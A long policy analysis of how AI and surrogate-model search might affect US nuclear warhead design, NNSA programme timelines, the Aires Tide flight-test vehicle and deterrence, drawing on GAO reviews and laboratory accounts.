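A search looks for the highest score, and a design can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. The more designs the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that the simulator greatly overrates. Suppose 100 designs are equally good and the simulator's error on each is independent, with a standard deviation of 10%. The design with the highest score will on average appear 25% better than it is. With 10,000 designs, the figure is nearly 40%. Similar designs usually have similar errors, which weakens the effect, but a search that can move freely will still tend towards designs that the simulator overrates.

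Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Co4ICF*, measured this with a surrogate for laser fusion. A program learned by trial and error which laser pulses scored well on the surrogate. As the program moved away from the pulses in the training data, the surrogate's error grew and eventually rose sharply. In a second version, the team regularly ran the physics code on pulses the search then favoured and retrained the surrogate on the results, which kept the error within bounds. They then checked the final pulses with a two-dimensional code that the search had not used.

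| Search method | Simulated yield, as a share of the original pulse's |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (combines and mutates the best designs) | 122% |
| Learning program, fixed surrogate | 126% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 174% |
| Learning program, fixed surrogate with extra training runs | 175% |
| Learning program, surrogate retrained during the search | 247% |

The last two methods used the same number of extra simulations and differed only in which pulses they simulated. One drew them from the original range and the other from the region where the search was going. Which pulses a laboratory simulates can therefore matter as much as how many. The table has only one final pulse per method, so some of the gaps between methods may be due to luck.

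Retraining corrects errors in the surrogate but not in the physics code it is trained on. If anything, it steers the search towards designs that score well because of the code's errors. In laser fusion, a thinner shell tends to move faster but breaks up more easily. A one-dimensional code captures the gain in speed but cannot represent the break-up, so a search that relies on it may keep making the shell thinner. This makes the two-dimensional check in Zhao's study valuable, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their codes captures the uneven growth that matters in real implosions. They also warn that methods for improving implosions could in principle be applied to weapons.

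Errors that all the codes share show up only in experiments. This is a particular problem for warheads, because most of the old test data no longer applies once a search has moved far from the tested designs.

### Choosing what to optimise

In all these demonstrations, people chose the objective, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a combination of fuel density, size and temperature as a stand-in for yield. In their final results, the pulse from Bayesian optimisation scored 19% higher on this measure than the pulse from the fixed surrogate with extra training, yet it released slightly less energy. In the fluid-mixing study, the variables appear to have included the strength of gravity. Weaker gravity slows mixing, but a capsule designer can't choose it freely.

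A single score from a single simulation also does not measure robustness. For example, one capsule might release 10 units of energy when everything goes perfectly, which happens in four shots out of ten, and 1 unit otherwise, for an average of 4.6. Another might release 7 units every time. A search that simulates only the perfect case will choose the first capsule, even though the second releases more energy on average.

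Livermore's ICECap project now tries to avoid this mistake. In *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan*, Humbird, Kustowski and colleagues describe how the project simulates each candidate design several times with realistic flaws in the capsule and the laser, based on how much past shots have varied, and looks for designs whose yield is both high and repeatable. With 50 variations of each design, a search over 300 designs takes 15,000 runs instead of 300, which is one reason to want a machine like El Capitan.

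A factory also has to be able to make the design. Radha and colleagues point out that engineering limits link the physics of a fusion capsule to how well it can be made, how the laser delivers energy and what the instruments can measure. ICECap includes some of these limits. For a warhead, designers would have to add cost, service life and whether the plants can make the parts reliably.

One way to combine several aims is to give each a weight and add up the weighted scores. Menon and colleagues did this in the 40-design study, where they rewarded a fast-moving boundary as well as a smooth one. Different weights would have produced a different winner. Designers can also ask for the Pareto front, the full set of designs that can't be improved on one aim without getting worse on another, and see the trade-offs before choosing from it.

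Safety is better treated as a constraint that rules designs out than as part of such a trade-off. A warhead must not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident, and no gain in performance makes up for a higher chance of one. Even with that constraint, the search accounts only for accidents that somebody has thought to simulate. The National Research Council's warning about designers making a weapon more powerful but less safe applies equally to a search program.

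NEI Magazine suggests that agents like MADA could one day help with weapons certification. For that use, the search would also have to stay close to designs that worked in the Nevada tests, because a large predicted improvement is of little use without supporting evidence, and a laboratory that cannot test has limited means of getting it. This would restrict how much an automated search could find, since much of its appeal is that it explores designs people haven't tried.

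People still have to set these limits and decide when a result is too good to be true. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues build some of that judgement into the search. Their program offers an expert two possible trials, one based on the data alone and the other also on the expert's earlier preferences, and shows which inputs led to each suggestion. The expert picks one, and the program gives the preferences less weight as results come in. This works well when the expert can tell a promising trial from a bad one, but gives less protection when the expert and the physics code have overlooked the same thing.

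## Whether AI can shorten the development of a warhead

Automated search can save designers days on a single study, but a warhead takes ten years or more to develop, and design is only part of the work. NNSA hopes AI can also speed up the rest. On 1 December 2025, a week after the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, it invited AI companies, universities and think tanks to send ideas. NNSA (2025) listed faster weapons development among its aims and sought partners to help develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. The invitation covered AI for classified work, training data, the models themselves and ways of working with partners. These topics mostly concern software and data, but much of the delay in recent programmes has come from missiles, factories and parts.

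### The official phases and how long they take

NNSA's *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle* (2022) describes the steps that lead to a new warhead.

| Phase | Main work |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept study | Officials make a first assessment of an idea for a weapon |
| 2. Feasibility study | They check that the idea is technically possible and develop alternatives |
| 2A. Design definition and cost study | They refine the design, the schedule and the cost estimate |
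| 3. Development engineering | Engineers test and evaluate the chosen design |
| 4. Production engineering | NNSA adapts the design for manufacture and prepares equipment and tools |
| 5. First production | The plants make and test the first parts and warheads |

Phase 6 covers full production and service, and Phase 7 covers retirement. Refurbished and modified weapons go through a matching series numbered 6.1 to 6.6. In December 2024 GAO found that only one programme was in the original series: the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles. No weapon has gone through that whole series since the end of the Cold War.

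Most of the dates below come from the same GAO review, which gives NNSA's plans as of July 2024.

| Weapon | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-12 bomb | Start of programme, 2010 | Full production, June 2022 | About 12 years |
| W80-4 cruise missile warhead | Development engineering, February 2019 | First unit, September 2027 (planned) | 8.6 years |
| W87-1 missile warhead | Development engineering, May 2023 | First unit, December 2030 to June 2032 (planned) | 7.6 to 9.1 years |
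| W93 missile warhead | Feasibility study, May 2022 | First unit, mid-2030s (planned) | About 13 years |
| B61-13 bomb | Public announcement, October 2023 | First unit, 2025 | Under 2 years |

Only the W80-4 and W87-1 rows start and end at the same stages. In 2023, NNSA's cost-estimating office thought June 2028 was a more likely date for the first W80-4, which would make the W80-4's time 9.3 years.

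Much of this time comes after the main design work. GAO reports that the W80-4 moved into production engineering in March 2023. It had spent four years in development engineering, and NNSA allowed another four and a half to reach the first unit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads* reports that the W87-1's final design review is planned for December 2027, three years before the earliest date for a finished warhead.

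The B61-13 is the exception, as the acting head of NNSA told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the first bomb was "almost a full year ahead of schedule" (Defense Daily's *First Production Unit of B61-13 Gravity Bomb Could Be Out This Month*). NNSA builds it on the B61-12's production line, with non-nuclear parts from that programme. The B61-12 dates from 2010 and spent four years in development engineering alone (Defense Daily's *NNSA Authorizes Last Development Phase for B61-12*). The B61-13 was presumably quick because NNSA had already done most of the slow work for the B61-12. Reusing a design and a production line, which doesn't need AI, is therefore the best-proven way to get a bomb sooner.

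### What holds programmes up

The Defense Department decides what a weapon must do and which conditions it must survive between storage and target. The Nuclear Weapons Council gives these requirements final approval only in Phase 3, and GAO warns that changing them can greatly affect schedule and cost. An AI agent might show officials within days how a new requirement would affect a design, which could help them settle the requirement sooner. They would still have to weigh it against military plans and budgets.

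Engineers then have to turn laboratory devices into products. NNSA rates each technology on a nine-level readiness scale, where level 4 means roughly that it works in a laboratory. Critical technologies are now supposed to reach at least level 5 before Phase 3 begins, though this rule is newer than the B61-12 and W80-4 programmes. When the B61-12 entered that phase, only 12 of the 37 technologies that the cost-estimating office tracked had reached level 5. For the W80-4 it was 5 of 42, and the office's forecast for the W87-1 was 8 of 108. Officials told GAO that programmes sometimes set optimistic schedules because a laboratory can make a few samples on site, but reliable manufacture then takes longer. Los Alamos developed a detonation device meant to improve safety and security, but ran out of time to perfect it, so some programmes kept the older technology.

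Designers who finish a warhead early may have to wait longer for its missile, because flight tests depend on new missiles and re-entry vehicles that the Air Force and Navy are developing at the same time as NNSA develops the warheads. The W80-4 team needed test flights before the Air Force had a prototype missile, so it used an aeroplane to imitate the missile's flight. The W87-1 depends on the Sentinel missile, which was running two years late in January 2024, and officials said that delays in the Air Force's programmes could set back the warhead's flight tests by up to a year or longer. The W93 team will not get flight data on its new re-entry body until March 2027.

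A single bad part can delay a whole programme. In 2019 NNSA found a problem with a part it had bought for both the B61-12 and the upgrade of the W88 warhead. Replacing it added about $850 million to their combined cost and is the main reason the two programmes are due to finish 12 and 18 months late. Programmes can also lose suppliers. The manufacturer of an ingredient for the W80-4's new high explosive has announced that it will stop production, and the W87-1 and B61-12 need similar explosives.

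The supply of plutonium pits may be the hardest limit on new warheads. The W80-4 and B61-12 reuse old pits, but the W87-1 needs new ones, and the United States has not made them regularly since 1989. NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2025 put Los Alamos at 30 pits a year by the end of fiscal 2032, four years later than it had estimated in 2021. Los Alamos is trying to reach that rate closer to 2028, though less reliably. Savannah River may not reach its planned 50 a year until the end of fiscal 2038. The W87-1 is due to enter full production in 2033, so if its design were ready several years earlier, few pits would be available for it. At 30 a year, the pits for a hypothetical order of 300 warheads would take ten years to make.

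The other factories have similar problems. NNSA expects to finish its new uranium plant at Y-12 no earlier than 2030, and parts of the present site date from the 1940s. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that combined delays on major projects had grown from 9 years to 30 by June 2025, while overruns had risen from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. GAO found that eight of 12 major projects still in their early stages were on hold, had design changes or problems, or were being assessed for how these setbacks would affect their schedules.

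The programmes also have too few people to manage them. In March 2024 between seven and nine federal employees ran each programme that had not yet reached production. The W80-4 alone has 45 technical teams across the sites, and slow hiring contributed to a two-year delay in its first unit. Language models could plausibly help by tracking changes and drafting documents. But in July 2026 GAO reported that NNSA had not fully assessed how much it needs to spend on scientific staff and equipment over the next 20 years.

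Certification adds work throughout a warhead's development, although the formal judgement comes at the end. Each part that a plant makes by a new process needs new experimental evidence, and many of the experiments take place in facilities that are decades old. Surrogate models can speed up the calculations for that evidence, but people still have to do the experiments.

### Aires Tide

NNSA's main evidence that AI can speed up development is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight-test vehicle with instruments that measure the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories and the Kansas City plant made it together, and NNSA (2026) calls it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission. However, the work began in October 2025, a month before the executive order that created the mission, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires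 Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors and power connections, and to help it withstand heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The team connected the AI to its simulation programs. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. The design agents at Livermore and Los Alamos work in much the same way, but the Sandia team went on to build its design. Engineers, who would otherwise have spent most of their time setting up simulations, had more time for engineering.

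*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes the AI as a commercial frontier model that runs on the laboratories' classified computers, with safeguards adapted to national security work. SIGNAL Media calls it "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3, which Los Alamos has confirmed is on Venado. El Capitan calculated the heat flow and vibration.

A 3D printer then made the body from a nickel alloy. The team divided the 11-foot cone into seven pieces that fit inside one another so the machine could print them all at once, which took less than six days. An earlier prototype, printed in January, was made of a carbon-fibre composite. The team also made smaller versions for tests at Sandia.

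On 19 May 2026 Sandia dropped a half-scale version from a balloon over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA reports two successful drops from 32,000 feet that month. SIGNAL Media reports that both vehicles were smaller versions and that the team recovered one. The published accounts do not mention a flight by the full-size vehicle, which went on display on the National Mall in Washington that June.

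The drops could test whether the vehicle was stable and its sensors worked, but not whether it would survive re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object that falls 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres a second. A warhead from a long-range missile enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second, and heating at that speed is far more severe.

### Seven times faster, or five, or three

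NNSA announced that the product was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing". According to Sandia, the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and would normally take about two years, which makes it about 4.8 times faster. The traditional project would have to take 35 months for a five-month project to be seven times faster.

The two figures may measure different things. NNSA's wording could refer to manufacture alone, while Sandia's five months include design, construction and some tests, but not the balloon drops. Aerospace Testing International reported that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months, but the same article dates the drops to May. The period from the start of October to 19 May is about seven and a half months. If the usual two years includes a flight test, the speedup falls to about threefold.

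The cost figure is even harder to interpret. A Sandia executive spoke of "producing these vehicles in weeks" at 15 times lower cost, which suggests that the figure compares the cost of making a vehicle once the design exists. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratory has data from similar work to compare times and costs, but neither NNSA nor Sandia has published a baseline. Readers would need to know which earlier vehicle was used for the comparison, and whether the new cost includes staff, failed prototypes and time on two of the world's most powerful computers.

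It is also impossible to tell how much of the gain came from AI, because the project had a very fast printer, access to the best computers and the attention of NNSA's leaders. Turner said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever", which suggests that the printer accounted for some of the gain. Other projects had also been trying to make flight tests quicker. Kansas City National Security Campus' *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* describes a test vehicle that the campus made for the Responsive Development Experiment and that Los Alamos launched in June 2025. A vehicle like that might be a fairer comparison than a traditional one. An even better test would be to have two teams design the same vehicle, one with AI and one without, and print both on the same machine.

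Aires Tide tests whether engineers can develop an instrument carrier quickly. Sandia describes it as a concept demonstrator that is not for production. It contains no nuclear explosive and doesn't have to stay reliable through decades of storage. If one breaks up in flight, engineers can change the design and print another. Engineers developing a warhead have to convince the laboratory director, without a nuclear test, that the nuclear explosive will work. Aires Tide doesn't test whether AI makes that easier.

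### The limit on total speed-up

If a programme takes T years, design accounts for a fraction f of them, and AI makes design s times faster, the new total is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a programme takes 12 years, including three years of design. If AI makes design five times faster, design takes 0.6 years and the programme takes 9.6 years. The programme would take nine years even if design were instant.

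| Design speed | Design | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 5 times faster | 0.6 years | 9 years | 9.6 years |
| 7 times faster | 0.4 years | 9 years | 9.4 years |
| Instant | 0 years | 9 years | 9 years |

Whether the speed-up for Aires Tide was fivefold or sevenfold therefore matters little for the whole programme. Much better AI would also make little difference if it only helped with design. OpenAI's o3 was already an old model when NNSA announced Aires Tide, and newer models could probably do more of the design work. But they could save at most another 0.6 years beyond a fivefold speed-up.

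The calculation also assumes that the steps follow one another. In reality they overlap, and the programme can't finish before its slowest part. Suppose the same warhead needs a component from a new factory that opens in year ten, and finishing the first warhead takes another year. The factory doesn't delay the original 12-year plan. If design is five times faster, however, the first warhead has to wait for the factory and arrives after 11 years instead of 9.6. The programme saves one year, and making design instant would save nothing more.

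If design were five times faster, NNSA would still have to cut the other nine years of work by 40%, to 5.4 years, to finish the 12-year programme in six.

### Could AI shorten the other nine years?

Supporters of AI can reasonably object that those nine years are not fixed. Much of the time goes on correcting mistakes that somebody could have caught earlier. The W87-1's system cables and other components fell behind the programme's design schedule, and some needed major redesign. If engineers can design, print and test a part in weeks, they can find out before Phase 3 begins whether a plant can make it. NNSA set up an office in 2019 to develop technologies before a weapon programme needs them, and faster prototyping would help it do so. Having, say, 30 of the W80-4's 42 technologies ready instead of 5 might have saved more time than any improvement in designing the warhead itself.

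AI may also speed up inspection. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a camera system that photographs each layer of a 3D-printed part and uses AI to measure it during printing. The researchers demonstrated it on a production-scale part too large for a conventional CT scanner. A plant could use such a system to stop a bad print early instead of finding the fault after days of work. Livermore hopes printers will eventually use these measurements to correct themselves.

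The handoff from laboratory to plant could improve too. Turner's team found sharing design files between sites harder than the engineering. A common digital system would help every programme, and Livermore's Brad Wallin hopes Genesis will provide one. Williams expects Genesis to find new materials and speed up production as well as improve designs. It is unclear how much Genesis money will go to production. Livermore leads ten first-phase Genesis projects, but the subjects it lists are mostly general science, such as fusion, biology and materials.

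Aires Tide itself might help most with flight data. Warhead engineers often have to wait for the military's missiles, and NNSA has sought agreements with the Air Force to fly a first W87-1 test unit on rocket flights that are already planned. Sandia Lab News reports that engineers launched a small research rocket to gather re-entry vibration data and check their simulations for the W93. A cheap vehicle that is ready in months would let engineers gather flight data more often, if it can survive a rocket flight. This would help in an area where several programmes face difficulties, without requiring anyone to trust an AI model's judgement about a nuclear explosion.

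The case against large time savings is that AI can't speed up the slowest steps much. Builders still have to construct plutonium plants and make them safe. Materials that have to last for decades need ageing tests, and although engineers can speed these up with heat, they then have to show that the accelerated ageing resembles natural ageing. Language models can't make the Air Force's missile arrive sooner. They might help managers spot construction problems, but NNSA's construction delays have got much worse in the past few years, so better management would first have to stop the delays from growing.

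New manufacturing methods also add to the work of certification. The W80-4 will use 3D-printed components, which no weapon in the stockpile has ever had. Before NNSA can accept them, engineers have to show that they are compatible with the other materials, perform as required and last long enough. Officials are confident that engineers can show this, but the extra tests partly offset the time saved by printing. The same applies to new materials discovered with AI. If designs become very easy to change, designers may keep changing them, and each late change can make earlier tests less relevant.

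It seems plausible that in the next decade AI could save a year or two in developing a warhead that needs new pits and a new missile, but not that it could halve the time. The prospects are better for test vehicles, non-nuclear parts and weapons that keep an existing nuclear design, because their makers can test them fully or rely on earlier tests. Williams wants weapons beyond the current plan soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions, but he too concedes there is probably no "silver bullet" for making warheads quickly.

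### Evidence of a real shortening

The most convincing evidence that AI can shorten development would be a warhead programme that goes from the start of development engineering to its first unit in much less than the 7.6 to 9.3 years now expected for the W87-1 and W80-4. The weapon would have to be comparable to those two. Another B61-13 would be weak evidence because it would be built from a recent predecessor's parts on an existing production line.

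That evidence is many years away, but there will be earlier signs. The W93 team planned to finish its weapon design and cost report by December 2026, and its first flight data are due in March 2027. If AI is helping, the programme should meet or beat such dates. It should also enter Phase 3 with more of its technologies ready than the W80-4, which had 5 of 42. NNSA's cost-estimating office could also bring forward its most likely date for the first unit. Because that office does not run the programme, its estimate would be better evidence than an announcement by the programme's managers.

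GAO plans to repeat its review of the weapon programmes every two years, so the next review is due around the end of 2026. To make the comparison with the previous review fair, NNSA would have to use the same readiness scale and list the critical technologies in advance. NNSA had no formal process for choosing those technologies in 2024, and GAO reported in March 2026 that NNSA had still not finished writing one. Without such a process, a programme could appear further ahead only because its managers had left the difficult technologies off the list.

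Developing a single component with AI could provide evidence of whether AI saves time sooner than developing a whole warhead. NNSA could choose a non-nuclear part that it already has to replace, record beforehand how long similar parts took, and use AI from the first sketch to accepted production. The measured time should include time spent on rejected parts, redesigns and checking the AI's work. The part would also have to pass the same tests as its predecessors, since reducing the tests could also shorten development.

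## What faster weapons design would mean for deterrence

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, wants nuclear weapons developed faster mainly because of the effect he expects on rivals. In his September 2026 article, he argues that if the United States can quickly field nuclear weapons tailored to a particular need, its rivals have less reason to seek an advantage by introducing new kinds of their own. He denies that this is an arms race with Russia or China, and calls it a "capabilities race" centred on advanced science and manufacturing.

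He had given a fuller version that May in a speech, *Remarks at SW21* (Williams, 2026). The United States chose most of its current warhead programmes over a decade ago, and he thinks the balance of power has changed since then, so new weapons have to arrive on "threat-relevant timelines", early enough to influence rivals' decisions. He also thinks delivering warheads on time shows rivals that the United States can keep up a long competition. In his view, the main goal of modern deterrence is to stop an adversary from using nuclear weapons first. He lists six pillars for this: flexible response, a guaranteed second strike (the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack), deterrence tailored to each adversary, a hedge, protection of allies, and "calculated ambiguity".

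Williams wants to build new weapons as well as the capacity to make them. NNSA's Rapid Capabilities Team, set up in 2025, aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. In *Testimony Statement* (Williams, 2026), he told Congress that NNSA would demonstrate new systems within two years and have them ready to field within another two, so the 2028 goal may refer only to demonstrations.

### The logic of a fast response

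The argument assumes a rival that weighs the cost of a new weapon against the advantage it would bring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weapon costs the rival 40 units and gives it an advantage worth 10 units a year until the United States fields a response. American intelligence discovers the weapon four years before it enters service, and the United States starts work on its response at once.

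| Time the United States needs | Rival's lead | Value of the lead | Worth a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 8 years | 80 | Yes |
| 9.6 years | 5.6 years | 56 | Yes |
| 5 years | 1 year | 10 | No |

A 12-year programme would take 9.6 years if AI made design five times faster and nothing else changed. In this example that isn't fast enough to deter the rival, but the Rapid Capabilities Team's upper target of five years is. If the rival also speeds up and gives only one year's warning, its lead grows back to four years and it breaks even.

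The calculation also assumes that the American weapon cancels the rival's advantage, which is doubtful for the weapons that worry NNSA. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities* mentions underwater drones and hypersonic glide vehicles, both ways of delivering a warhead. A new American warhead would not stop either from reaching its target. If the rival built them to ensure it could retaliate despite missile defences, it would keep that ability whatever new warhead the United States fielded.

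The Cold War offers little support for the idea that designing weapons faster discourages a rival from developing its own. The United States produced more than 65 types of warhead between 1945 and 1992, or about one new design every nine months, according to *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2014). The Soviet Union still kept introducing new weapons. It might have built more against a slower opponent, but there is no obvious sign that American speed discouraged it.

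Williams told Exchange Monitor, in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*, that the United States "slept for almost 30 years" while Russia, China and North Korea continued to advance. This is good evidence that American restraint did not stop these countries, but it doesn't show that faster American weapons design would stop them.

### Factories in place of reserve warheads

The hedge in Williams's list is an old part of US policy. The United States keeps warheads in reserve in case a type in service develops a fault or relations with a rival get much worse. The Washington Times (2022) put the reserve at about 2,200 of some 3,750 warheads. In principle, a country that could make new warheads quickly would need fewer spares.

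Boyd traces this idea, known as a "responsive infrastructure", to the Bush administration's nuclear posture review of 2002. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration also hoped to shrink the reserve as the factories improved. The next review, in 2018, said the United States had "fallen short" in keeping such an infrastructure modern, AIP reported.

Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argues in his introduction to *Deterrence and the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* (Gordon-Hagerty, 2020) that deterrence depends partly on the ability to maintain and build weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited thousands of Soviet weapons but not the industry to maintain them. In Ford's view, their deterrent would have decayed even if they could have launched the weapons. A rival also has less to gain from a build-up if it knows that the United States can always match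 it.

Faster design supports this idea less than one might expect. In 2004 Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, set goals of one year to fix a fault in the stockpile, 18 months to adapt a weapon and three to four years to produce a new warhead. The Rapid Capabilities Team's target of three to five years is roughly what NNSA wanted two decades ago. According to a Pentagon handbook that Boyd cites, reserve warheads take from six months to five years to return to service, depending on their category. Even if the team meets its target, a new design will take about as long as returning the slowest of these warheads to service.

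Production is a tighter limit. At the official requirement of 80 new plutonium pits a year, the plants would take more than 27 years to make pits for 2,200 warheads. Crises develop much faster. Boyd points out that the United States began to suspect there were Soviet missile sites in Cuba in August 1962, and by late October President Kennedy was speaking publicly about the prospect of nuclear war.

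The idea looks more useful against technical faults, since a warhead already in service may need a replacement part. But Boyd thinks finding a fault and devising a repair is arguably the quickest step. Servicing warheads spread across submarines, missile silos and bomber bases takes longer. AI would again speed up a part of the work that takes relatively little time.

The most ambitious version does away with assembled weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that countries dismantle their arsenals but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Michael Mazarr proposed a similar idea in 1997, called "virtual nuclear arsenals". *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) calls the idea "countervailing reconstitution" and traces it to the start of the nuclear age.

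The usual objection is that every serious crisis would become a race to rebuild. The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling thought that "the urge to preempt would dominate". New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* explains that a country that expects to rebuild more slowly has to start earlier, and the country in the lead is tempted to strike before the other finishes.

Faster design would not help much here, because countries in a hurry would rebuild weapons they already know how to make. Any effect it did have would probably be harmful, because it would widen the gap between countries that rebuild quickly and those that rebuild slowly. The danger is much smaller while both sides keep weapons that can survive an attack, as the United States and Russia do today. Boyd still expects a milder version of the same spiral if either country starts adding warheads when tensions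 are high.

### What a rival would see

Such spirals start because neither side can be sure what the other intends, and AI makes intentions harder to read. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that satellites can detect submarines and missile silos under construction but not software. Even an inspector in the building cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code, which a determined country could disguise. China can read that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on a classified computer, but it can't see whether staff use them to study ageing parts or design new weapons.

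Rivals also have to guess how much difference AI makes. OpenAI, which interviewed senior national security leaders, reports that the technology's future is unclear enough to support incompatible views of the security landscape. A military planner facing that uncertainty will probably assume the worst. NNSA's claim to have built something seven times faster, even though it was an instrument carrier, gives planners a reason to do so.

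Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, sees the uncertainty as an advantage. In her essay for *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025), she argues that rivals who have seen the United States develop weapons quickly will consider aggression riskier, whether or not the country deploys anything new. She adds that speed would let it respond to a surprise without a "destabilizing" crash programme. This second argument is the best reply to the critics, because a government that knows it can catch up has less reason to panic. The argument is stronger for a capacity held in reserve than for one that comes with two new weapons by 2028, because rivals will also respond to the weapons.

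Williams replies that the critics have cause and effect backwards. Rivals justify their build-ups as reactions to American policy, he says, but only the United States paused for long after the Cold War. He may be right about who moved first, but a rival that is wrong about American intentions can still respond by building more weapons.

The kind of weapon also matters for deterrence. Williams wants "prompt, precise, and proportional" weapons, particularly for regional wars. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that the United States, China and Russia are all pursuing "more usable" tactical weapons. The 2026 National Defense Strategy also stresses "escalation management", a phrase absent from earlier strategy documents, according to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*.

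Supporters of smaller weapons say they deter better because a threat to destroy cities in answer to one small strike is hard to believe. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, writes in the same volume as Budil that the balance of regional nuclear forces favours America's adversaries in both Europe and the Indo-Pacific. But a smaller weapon is more believable because a president might use it, and a rival can't be certain that the president would use it only in reply. This objection applies to any such weapon, however long it took to design, but AI would add to the problem by making more of them possible sooner.

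### AI in other countries' laboratories

So little is public about AI in other countries' weapons laboratories that we can't easily tell who is ahead in Williams's capabilities race. Williams, in his May speech, and Budil, in her essay, both argue for speed on the grounds that rivals are advancing, but neither gives an example of a foreign laboratory using AI to design a warhead. Lin writes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control, and warhead design is at least as secret. Britain, France and China have all made public statements about human control of nuclear weapons, but these concern decisions to use the weapons and don't describe how their scientists design them.

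Other countries could copy the methods, though the evidence for this is indirect. France and China both run large fusion lasers at their weapons laboratories, so their scientists face the same problem as Livermore's, and Livermore has published much of its work on it. Budil writes that barriers to entry have fallen or disappeared in many strategic technologies. Britain works closely with the American laboratories on warheads and could presumably learn the methods from them directly.

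Russia may need AI less than the United States does. In 2023, the Congressional commission on strategic posture found that Russia's modernised warhead design and production infrastructure has significant surplus capacity (cited in National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). A country with spare production capacity can respond quickly with designs it already has. The United States has El Capitan and the newest AI models but is still rebuilding its ability to make pits, so it could lead in design and still field new warheads later than Russia.

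### How much warhead design matters

Most debates about deterrence concern whether enough weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. Defense Priorities describes a school of thought that sees a new and more dangerous nuclear age, mainly because accurate new weapons threaten the forces meant for retaliation. That threat has little to do with warhead design.

Suppose a country has 400 warheads, of which 10% would survive a surprise attack, and 95% of the survivors would work. It could retaliate with 38 warheads. Raising reliability to 99% would add fewer than two. If better hiding places or more submarines let 20% survive, it could retaliate with 76, even with reliability still at 95%.

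Warhead numbers and delivery systems also dominate the current competition. Mason notes that the Pentagon expected China to grow from about 500 warheads in 2025 to more than 1,000 by 2030. A better American design would not reduce that total. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) points out that the supply of missiles and bombers largely limits how many reserve warheads the United States can put back into service. The Defense Department doesn't seem to be waiting for new designs. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that an official named Kadlec told a House subcommittee the department's work on additional regional options would focus on "using the existing stockpile and existing platforms".

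Design matters for particular targets and for the range of choices a president has. The W76-2 gave submarines a low-yield warhead in 2019. Williams told Congress that the B61-13 provides options against certain harder and large-area targets, and NNSA is studying ways to reach deeply buried ones. If a rival thinks a bunker protects its leaders, a weapon that can reach the bunker may change its calculations. But the W76-2 and the B61-13 both came quickly because they used existing production lines, so they are weak evidence that deterrence needs faster design.

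AI could have a larger effect on deterrence outside the weapons laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that if AI became good at finding or tracking other countries' nuclear forces, those countries might build more weapons because they doubted they could retaliate. If better tracking halved the share of warheads that survive an attack, from 10% to 5%, the country in the example could retaliate with 19 warheads instead of 38. Making its warheads perfectly reliable would then raise the number only from 19 to 20.

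### Confidence in the warheads that already exist

A warhead deters only if others believe it will probably work. Officials can weaken that belief even when the warheads are sound. In 2008 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said there was "absolutely no way" to keep a credible deterrent with fewer weapons unless the United States either tested or modernised. Modernisation then slowed, and Boyd asks whether officials would accept the implication of Gates's statement, that the arsenal had begun to lose credibility.

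An AI error found late could reduce confidence in several warhead types at once. Suppose both design laboratories rely on a surrogate model trained on the same material data, and an experiment five years later shows that the model's predictions of how an old part behaves were wrong. The warheads would be no worse than before, but the laboratories could no longer trust their estimated margins for those types. The directors would have to report this in their annual letters, and the laboratories would have to redo years of analysis.

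Having several types of warhead protects a country against separate faults but not against a shared one. If each of four types had an independent 2% chance of a serious hidden fault, the chance that all four were faulty would be about one in six million. If there were also a 1% chance of a single mistake affecting all four, that chance would rise to about one in 100. These numbers are invented, and most surrogate errors would only lead to too much confidence in an estimate. Still, the United States relies on two design laboratories to check each other's work, and they now share El Capitan and the language model on Venado. They should therefore keep some of their methods separate, even if that takes more time.

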